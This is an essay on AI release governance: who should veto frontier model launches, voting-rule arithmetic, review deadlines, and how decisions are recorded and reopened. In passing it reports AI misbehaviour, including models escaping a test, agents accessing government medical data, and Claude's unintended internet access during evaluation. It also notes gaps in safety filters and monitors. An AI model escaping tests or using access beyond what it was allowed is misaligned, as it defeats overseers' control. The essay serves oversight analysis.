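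Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar considered a draft bill that would have gone further by requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that no text was public and that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection also blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

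Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Public affairs professor Steven Cohen expects the administration to veto whatever Congress passes (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

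### Blocks that expire

Third Way's proposal takes the opposite approach to OpenAI's. Sexton wants a mandatory review of whether a model is safe to release, and wants models that fail to be kept off the market. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the review. Both approvals and blocks would be time-bound and reversible as far as possible.

Suppose reviewers find a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with biological weapons, and they block the model for 60 days. The developer knows what to fix and when the next decision is due. On day 60 the reviewers must lift the block or justify a new one, so they cannot keep the model off the market just by failing to act. An approval can also expire, so that reviewers check the model again after attackers have had months to find new methods.

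Sexton does not specify what should happen if a block expires before the reviewers have checked the repair. If the model can then go on sale automatically, an overloaded agency would cause the same problem as under OpenAI's plan, 60 days later. The safer default would be to renew the block briefly for any model that has failed a test, since the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence against an untested model.

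### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. Stanton describes them in detail.

The first would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Because this requirement would apply before public launch, it could have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face incident.

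The second contains the veto. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others. The government could block commercial releases, training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid what Amodei calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June directive against his company's model is an obvious example of what such a process should prevent.

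The third would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. The fourth would gate one internal use by lengthening Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research and making it compulsory for everyone. The fifth would slow capabilities progress across the industry, and is the least specific of the five about what a company would have to do.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had also offered lawmakers a narrower draft bill, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics quoted in the article objected to letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

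Whether a regulator can block "unacceptable" risks or only "imminent" ones could decide a case like GPT-6 Astra's. Before the launch, OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra could attack well-protected systems, but nobody could identify a specific attack that was about to happen. A regulator limited to imminent risks might have had no grounds to intervene, while one that could block unacceptable risks could have asked whether the safeguards were good enough. An imminence test suits an emergency shutdown much better than a decision made before anyone has used the model.

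Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states can mostly exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### Data protection: a gate for organisations that use AI

A hospital, employer or welfare office that adopts an AI tool may cause harm even if the model passed every test its developer ran. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, sets a separate gate for these organisations.

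Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Extensive automated evaluation of people always needs an assessment if it leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, show that this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out its safeguards.

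If the assessment shows that the risk would stay high, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the national data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take six more for a complex case. It can also ban the processing. The authority keeps all its powers to intervene even if it misses its deadline, so the organisation does not then get the legal protection that OpenAI's proposal would give a developer.

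Regulators have used these rules, which do not mention chatbots, to delay or interrupt major AI products. In March 2023 Italy's authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. That June, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish authority said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later.

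The gate has two limits. An organisation decides for itself whether its safeguards have reduced the risk, so it can avoid the consultation through a careless or optimistic assessment. The law also would not normally cover the danger that a model helps someone build a weapon, because it protects the people whose data an organisation uses.

### A benefits tool, from assessment to shutdown

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place.

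A federal agency that receives 200,000 applications for disability benefits a year might want an AI tool to read them and recommend whether to approve each one. The tool would count as high-impact because caseworkers would rely on its recommendations.

The agency first tests the tool on 2,000 past applications in conditions close to real use. The tool wrongly recommends refusal for 1% of applicants with digital medical records, but for 6% of those with handwritten ones. If a tenth of all applicants have handwritten records, the tool would make about 3,000 such errors a year, 1,200 of them in this group. The 6% figure comes from only 12 errors among 200 people, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 10%.

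Staff then write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible harm and the cost. Someone in the agency who did not work on the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. Unlike SB 53, the memorandum therefore requires the agency to assess the benefits as well as the risks. In this case, the reviewer might recommend sending every handwritten file straight to a caseworker, which would remove 40% of the errors. The official could reasonably approve the tool on that condition if staff have been trained to question its recommendations and refused applicants can appeal to a person.

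Suppose the appeals process will not be ready for another four months, and the backlog of applications is growing. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for this tool only after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary.

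A backlog that leaves disabled people without money for months is a serious argument for a waiver. But the agency would discover many of its mistakes through appeals, so waiving them also hides evidence about whether the tool works. A better waiver would cover only the approvals, where a mistake doesn't deprive an applicant of money, and leave every refusal to a caseworker. The memorandum doesn't require that compromise, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver.

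If the agency launches the tool, it must keep monitoring it. Suppose that six months later, a new application form raises the tool's error rate on digital records from 1% to 4%, adding about 100 wrong recommendations a week. The agency needs a plan to stop using a high-impact tool that performs badly until the tool complies again, so it should return the work to caseworkers during repairs. The rule is easiest to follow if the agency has kept enough caseworkers to handle the applications.

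A welfare office in the EU would have to carry out a data protection impact assessment for the same tool. If it could not reduce the risk, it would have to consult the national authority before launching, and no chief AI officer could waive that duty. The authority could also order the office to stop using the tool after launch.

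## Who should hold the veto?

A law or a company's own rules can give a veto to almost anyone, from a product manager to a president. Whoever holds it should understand the model, gain nothing from its release and decide quickly. The people who bear the risk need a reason to accept the decision. The holder should also answer for blocking a useful model as well as for allowing the release of a dangerous one, because both mistakes do harm.

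None of the main candidates meets all of these conditions.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the model | Independence from the gains of release | Speed | Legitimacy | Mistake they have most reason to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product leadership | Best | Worst | Hours | Weak | Blocking a safe model |
| Internal safety officer | Very good | Poor if the chief executive can dismiss them | Hours or days | Weak | Depends on who appoints them |
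| Board committee | Depends on what managers report | Moderate | Days or weeks | Some, within the company | Usually blocking a safe model |
| Independent outside body | Good with access inside the company | Good unless the developer pays | Weeks | Some, if a law sets it up | Releasing a dangerous model |
| Government | Poor without expert staff | No share in the profits, but political interests | Hours to months | Strongest | Releasing a dangerous model |

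An official is under pressure to block a model, because they may lose their job if they approve a disastrous one, while few people will miss a useful one that was never released. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes this complaint about the US government's shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026, arguing that the debate ignored how much the models might improve safety. A product manager is instead under pressure to release.

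### The company that built the model

A developer's leaders know their model better than anyone else, and they can order fixes as well as delay its release. They also notice that waiting costs money. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a developer has only a few months to earn good margins on a new model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. Ball has an interest in the question because he has taken a job at OpenAI, a move he discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

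But a company that loses money every week also has a reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Some of the complaints by Jackson, who writes for the AI news site Transformer, are specific to OpenAI, such as its apparent failure for weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. But his main argument applies to any private company. The developer with the best model has much to gain, and some users responded to OpenAI's delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Developers that are behind have even more reason to rush. He therefore wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

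Jackson is right that a company should not have the final say over a release that could endanger other people. But OpenAI's own staff found the problems with GPT-6.1, and a regulator with less access might have missed them. His argument also gives no reason to stop a company from holding back its own model, so developers can keep that power while someone else gets the power to block a release they want.

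When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. People were safer only because Anthropic had made a careful choice.

### A safety officer, a board and an auditor

An internal safety officer can follow a model from the start of training, object before anyone sets a launch date, and check a fix the same day. Only the board should be able to appoint or dismiss the officer, so that the chief executive can't replace one who refuses to approve a model.

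Few developers describe such a role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on how they govern risk. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts a structure that most banks and many other large companies use. Researchers and product managers are responsible for managing the risks they create. Separate risk and compliance staff help them and challenge their work. Internal auditors check both groups and report directly to the board. At a release gate, the product team would argue that the model is safe, the risk staff would test that argument, and the auditors would check whether the test was serious.

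Critics of this structure say that risk staff may see only what the product team chooses to show them, and may not realise it. Risk staff can also pick up the attitudes of the people they are supposed to challenge, and when several groups share responsibility, each may leave a problem to the others. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the structure reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and a manager's impression of risk can be wrong.

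The theoretical case for auditors is stronger. A pause costs a company so much that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) suggests that auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether a company is treating its safety process as a formality. They could also question how it chose its tests, and employees could go to them with concerns that management had ignored. But senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

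*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) compares what auditors could examine. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly and are the most likely to delay a release. Audits of the release gate's rules, including who can override it, cost less and stay useful for longer because companies seldom change these rules. Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so about three launches would take place between annual audits of the gate. Checking a few individual releases as well would show whether staff follow the rules under pressure.

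Auditors should not hold the veto, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. They are most useful to the board, which otherwise relies on what executives tell it.

A board committee is well placed to settle a dispute between the safety officer and the product team because it can overrule or replace the chief executive, and its members aren't responsible for launching the product. But directors usually have duties to shareholders, and they have a much stronger claim to decide how much of the company's money to risk than how much danger people outside the company should accept.

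### An independent outside body

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal for the United States, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government already does at major banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and the examiners would check that developers had those safeguards.

Examiners who work in several companies could compare safeguards and spot a weak one more easily than each company's own staff. Being present for decisions also helps with the usual problems of outside audits, which Schuett lists as missing context, limited access to sensitive information and seeing the company at only one moment. But a developer that chooses and pays its examiners can replace a strict one with someone more accommodating. A public body could assign the examiners instead and charge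 all developers a fee.

An examiner can establish that a safeguard stops 99% of attacks, but technical expertise doesn't entitle them to decide whether 99% is enough. Elected representatives, or an agency that answers to them, should therefore set the standard, and an outside body should be able to block a model that fails to meet it.

### A government

A government can bind every developer in its territory, and voters can remove its leaders. It may also know more than the companies about foreign adversaries, as Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, acknowledges in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*. Chilson supports voluntary testing but thinks mandatory approval would create a false sense of security.

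Some critics fear that government approval would be slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that the FDA's approval process has held back promising medicines and that a similar process would hold back AI.

In June and July 2026, however, the US government acted quickly. Ball says it imposed export controls on frontier models "with about 90 minutes' notice". The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June and got permission for a broad release 12 days later. Delays like these would not ruin a company, though a formal process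 that covered many more models might take much longer.

The larger problem was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that the administration itself did not seem to know. Developers also had to negotiate with several agencies that sometimes disagreed (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had still not published its framework (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). OpenAI complied with the request but said such a process should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

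Secret standards also make it easier for officials to favour friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. It notes that the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) thinks an approval body would probably punish politically disfavoured companies. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) adds that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk.

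These critics agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. The Cato Institute treats the risk of retaliation as a reason not to have an approval body. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided the executive must disclose its actions, courts can review them and perhaps Congress can reverse them. The Center's answer is more convincing, because a government without this power would depend on every developer choosing to be careful. When the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* took a similar view, arguing that companies should not decide alone how to deploy such a model, but that improvised intervention without specific legal authority is a poor solution.

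Regulators may also know too little. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* asks how a government could certify that a model is safe when developers, with full access to their own models, still can't eliminate hallucinations. That is a good argument against a general certificate of safety. But a regulator can block a model on a narrower finding that testers can demonstrate, such as a jailbreak that reliably gets the model to help with biological weapons. AEI also warns that established companies can afford approval costs more easily than startups. A rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most startups.

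Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. She argued that making release harder would do nothing about those risks and would prolong the time companies have advanced models that independent experts cannot examine. She suggested that regulators could advise before release without holding a veto. Her objection is strong if the only gate is at public release. A government could address much of it by also reviewing internal deployment and letting outside experts test a model while its release is on hold.

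### How the voting rule changes the result

Reviewers make mistakes, so the result depends on how a company or regulator combines their judgements. Suppose each reviewer clears a dangerous model 20% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Each of three reviewers has a veto | 0.8% | 27.1% |
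| A majority of three decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three can approve the release | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If all three reviewers have a veto, a dangerous model gets through only when all three wrongly clear it, which happens 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. But a safe model also needs all three to clear it, which happens 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the time, so they block 27.1% of safe models. Under majority rule, a dangerous model gets through if exactly two reviewers are wrong (9.6%) or all three are (0.8%), for a total of 10.4%.

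Neither vetoes nor majority rule is always better. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, three vetoes stop about one more dangerous model than majority rule does, and block about 22 more safe ones. Vetoes are therefore worth having if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 250 times. Releasing a model that could help cause a pandemic might easily be that bad. Releasing one that is sometimes too flattering probably wouldn't be, so a company could sensibly use vetoes for catastrophic risks and majority votes for most other problems.

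Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at successive levels, with a polyarchy, in which several people or firms can each approve a project alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees and works out how much agreement they should require. It also includes the cost of each extra evaluation, which can outweigh the benefit of another opinion.

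Extra reviewers help much less if they all read the same report. Suppose the report on a dangerous model omits the danger 10% of the time, and all three reviewers clear the model when that happens. When the report is accurate, each reviewer independently clears the model by mistake one time in nine. Each would still clear 20% of dangerous models. But if each had a veto, 10.1% of dangerous models would get through, compared with 0.8% if all their mistakes were independent. With majority rule, the figure would be 13.1%. If all their mistakes came from the report, three reviewers would do no better than one under any voting rule.

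A company should therefore give its reviewers different evidence before it adds more reviewers. One reviewer could run new tests on the model while another interviews the staff who built the safeguards. They should record their views separately before they meet, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others.

Giving all five candidates a veto would be a mistake, because with the same error rates, five independent vetoes would block 41% of safe models. A better arrangement for severe risks would be to give one veto to a safety officer inside the company and one to a public body. If their mistakes were independent, those two vetoes would let through 4% of dangerous models and block 19% of safe ones. The board could settle disputes inside the company, and courts could settle disputes with the public body.

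### When several developers can each release

The AI industry as a whole is closer to a polyarchy. Even if every developer requires several layers of approval, the public is exposed to a dangerous kind of model as soon as one developer releases it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can go wrong even if everyone is trying to do good. In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The agent who overestimates the value most therefore decides for everyone. If the harm from the action equals one standard deviation of the error, each agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. With four agents, the chance that at least one will act is about 50%. In one of their historical examples, many people could have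 released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, to release a dozen or two in 1859.

AI developers can also reach different conclusions about similar risks. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The two companies were judging different models, so both may have been right.

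Suppose five developers have each trained a similar dangerous model, and each has three reviewers with vetoes. The chance that at least one developer releases its model is about 4%. If one of the five relies on a single reviewer instead, the chance rises to about 23%, and nearly all of that risk comes from that developer. This is the best argument for a government veto, because developers can't strengthen each other's release gates.

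Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position could hold a majority vote. A vote among AI developers would leave out people who never built such models because they thought it was a bad idea, as well as almost everyone the release would affect. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss this flaw in general terms.

A developer could also correct for its own likely optimism by setting a higher bar. Under one set of assumptions in Bostrom and colleagues, each of four agents should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation of the error above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is a mistake to assume the unilateralist's curse affects even rational agents who allow for it. But AI developers compete for customers, so each has a reason to lower its bar.

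Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without wide agreement. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. For AI, a mistake by the optimists matters most when the developer has released the weights and can't undo the decision.

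The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, to vetoes. If any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, as sometimes happens in the UN Security Council. Veto holders therefore need rules that limit the damage from mistaken vetoes.

### Rules for using and overruling a veto

**Burden of proof.** In May 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett floated a rule that AI systems must be "proven safe" before release, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). No model could pass a literal version of that rule, because no set of tests can rule out every danger. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer would benefit from running fewer tests. A fair compromise is to require the developer to show that a model meets published standards for a few severe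 risks. A reviewer who blocks the model should have to name the standard it fails.

**Missed deadlines.** For severe risks, a release should stay blocked, at least at first, if the reviewers haven't reached a decision. They might get 30 days and one 30-day extension. The clock should stop while they wait for documents from the developer, so that the developer can't use up the time by answering slowly. If the reviewers still haven't decided after the extension, a named senior official should have to approve or refuse the release within a week and give reasons. An ordinary update with no new dangerous abilities could reasonably be released if the reviewers run out of time.

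Suppose a developer whose model is blocked can appeal once to a new panel of three reviewers, who each have a veto and make independent mistakes. The share of safe models that stay blocked falls from 27.1% to 7.3%, while the share of dangerous models that get through rises only from 0.8% to 1.6%. That is a good tradeoff, but it gets worse with each further appeal. A developer that could try ten panels would get a dangerous model through 7.7% of the time. After one appeal, the developer should have to fix something or bring new evidence before trying again.

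Companies will appeal against blocks because they want to sell their models, but nobody has the same incentive to appeal against an approval. The rules should let safety staff and outside testers do so, and the release should be delayed briefly while someone considers the appeal.

In an emergency, one authorised person should be able to stop a release or suspend a model immediately, because a short interruption usually does less harm than a catastrophe. The order should expire after perhaps 14 days unless a full panel confirms it. Under a 14-day limit, the government would have had to justify its restrictions on Fable 5 or lift them four days earlier than it did.

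Releasing a blocked model in an emergency is riskier. Hospitals under cyberattack, for example, might urgently need a model that can find the flaw the attackers are using. Two people from different organisations should have to agree to the exception, and only the defenders who need the model should get access.

Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, so somebody needs the power to overrule their veto. Inside a company this should be the board, because a veto that the chief executive can cancel is only advice. Before the release, whoever overrules the reviewers should publish the objection and explain which part they reject, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If they reject it because they think the benefits justify the risk, they should say how large they think each is.

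## How are decisions recorded, and when are they reopened?

When a company overrules its reviewers and publishes their objection, outsiders can judge the objection only if they also have the evidence behind the decision. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave detailed test results but described the approval only briefly. A fuller record would include who approved the release, who disagreed, and what would lead the company to reverse its decision.

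### What a record should contain

Suppose a developer plans to release Heron, a hypothetical model that writes and repairs software, and host it on the company's own servers. The developer's record of the decision could fit on a page.

| Part of the record | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Decision and deciders | General release on 2 March, approved by Ana Ruiz (safety officer) and Tom Hale (chief executive) |
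| Threat models considered | A criminal gang uses Heron to break into companies; Heron attacks other systems on its own initiative during a long task |
| Threat model rejected | Help with biological weapons, because Heron did no better on biology tests than a model from 2023 |
| Evidence | With safeguards off, Heron took over 3 of 10 simulated company networks; with safeguards on, 600 attempts to get its help with an intrusion all failed |
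| Safeguards as deployed | Filters run on all public traffic; they are off for 40 internal security testers, whose sessions the company logs |
| Residual risk | Attackers similar to the testers would succeed in at most about 0.5% of attempts; nobody has tested more skilled attackers |
| Reason for accepting it | In a trial, Heron found 50 serious flaws in customers' software that older tools had missed |
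| Dissent | One of five reviewers wanted two more weeks of tests on long tasks |
| Condition of approval | No task may run for more than eight hours |
| What would reverse it | A jailbreak that works in over 5% of attempts; public traffic without filters for over a day; success on 6 of the 10 networks |
| Expiry | 2 September, unless the deciders renew the approval |

Readers need to see the rejected threat models because the worst mistake may involve a danger the company never tested for. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report says the company chooses threat models by looking for large and likely damage, a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and historically plausible scenarios. It also favours threats that would give little warning. Cyberattacks are not among its main threat models, which Mowshowitz finds odd. If Anthropic listed each threat it rejected and the criterion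 it failed, he could check the reasoning.

The entry on safeguards should specify which traffic each safeguard covers. Anthropic did this well for one safeguard in its February report: for more than 90% of employees, an AI monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding tool produced. But in the same report, Anthropic overlooked the platforms where contractors rate and test models, and its biological filters were not running there.

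Readers can use recorded dissent to judge how much confidence to place in a rating. According to The Next Web, Claude's review of the August report revealed that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating. Readers would learn more if the company also published the main arguments on each side.

### The documents developers use

No document in common use contains everything in Heron's record.

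| Document | What it covers | When it appears | Does it state when approval lapses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model's tests and safeguards | Usually at release | Not as a standard part |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The company's models and protections as a whole | Every three to six months | No, but Anthropic's policy lists events that require an update |
| OpenAI's model report | One model's risks and safeguards | At release, with later updates | OpenAI promises to document foreseeable conditions |
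| Safety case | One system in a stated use | Before the decision | Indirectly, through the claims it depends on |

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also review its earlier decisions, but it had none to review in the February report because that report was the first.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes analyses of single models, which also cover internal use. It has 30 days to publish one after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is a single-model analysis of Claude Mythos Preview.

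Anthropic redacts its public reports for legal, commercial, safety and privacy reasons. Since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief justification. Readers can see where something is missing but not how much it matters. In August, the company redacted a whole incident. Claude, in its review, described the incident as among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

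A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. For Heron, the top claim might be that general release on the company's servers will not significantly help criminals break into companies. The company could support it with two lower claims, each with its own evidence. The first is that Heron's safeguards stop nearly all requests for such help, and the second is that the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying. If someone disproved either lower claim, the company would have to reconsider the top one.

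Anthropic's numbered claims about misalignment work the same way. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the company acknowledges that many of the others would fail if this were false. Readers therefore know which discovery would undermine the argument, even though the report sets no expiry date.

OpenAI makes the most explicit promise about when the justification for a decision lapses. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It also promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards, but doesn't specifically promise to include these conditions. If OpenAI doesn't publish them, outsiders can't tell when one has occurred.

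### What should reopen a decision

A scheduled review catches slow changes that nobody reports as a problem. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

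METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on that Code, is stricter about the exception for unchanged models. A developer could use the exception only after finding no change in the model's capabilities, its tendencies, or the tools and access it has. Under OpenAI's wording, a model with new tools but no new abilities could be exempt from the routine update, although OpenAI separately promises an update if new integrations materially increase the risk.

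METR's template also requires quick tests at particular moments, such as before a developer gives a model new tools, lets new teams use it or relies on it for important internal work. For Heron, a plan to allow 24-hour tasks should reopen the decision, because the reviewers approved only eight-hour tasks.

People can also find ways to get better performance from a model that has not changed. If an outsider built software that let Heron take over seven of the ten simulated networks, the original evidence would be out of date. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect. Its current policy relies on the regular Risk Reports instead.

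A serious incident should reopen decisions at other companies too. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, Anthropic began checking its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone undetected since April, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). Mowshowitz says Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as problems with the model's alignment.

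Incidents of this kind led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Raising the rating is a sensible response to an unexpected incident, even if the company cannot yet identify which part of its argument was wrong.

A safeguard failure is harder to act on if nobody notices it. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological filters on its contractor platforms also turned off logging. When the company discovered the gap, it had to use another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from testers deliberately attacking the safeguards, and 62 others.

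Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the testers' 378 transcripts, chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But if 36 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic thought that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job as one of these testers, so reading all 378 would have been worth the effort. The company corrected its record by raising its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

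### Hosted models and released weights

Reopening a decision is most useful when the developer can act on the result. If Heron fails one of its conditions, the company can shorten the tasks it allows, restrict the model to vetted customers or withdraw it. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025. Customers who depend on a model will object to losing it, so the record should identify a smaller restriction to try first, if that would be safe.

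The company could do none of this if it had released Heron's weights. Suppose a mistaken approval does the same amount of harm every month. The mistake does 36 times as much harm if people use downloaded copies for three years as it does if the developer withdraws a hosted model after one month. The evidence for releasing weights also has to allow for methods that people may invent later, because the developer won't be able to withdraw the model when they do.

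For this reason, some standards may be impossible to meet with released weights. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes this about Anthropic's recommended standard for known biological weapons, which will probably require controls on how people use the model.

One developer's release can also affect another's decision. METR's template drops its strict security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

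### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed at least four of Anthropic's risk documents. The first was a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, for which Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal team all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

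METR was much more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR objected to the small sample and the way Anthropic asked the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

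METR agreed with the conclusion about automated R&D in Anthropic's Risk Report, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned for the public version, but *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a good argument for outside review, because a method that happens to give the right answer for one model may give the wrong one for the next.

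Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report under tighter limits. They saw only Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after receiving its comments. Still, a reviewer who knows a company can block publication may write more cautiously. METR expects different terms for future reviews, and Anthropic's policy already gives formal external reviewers more freedom.

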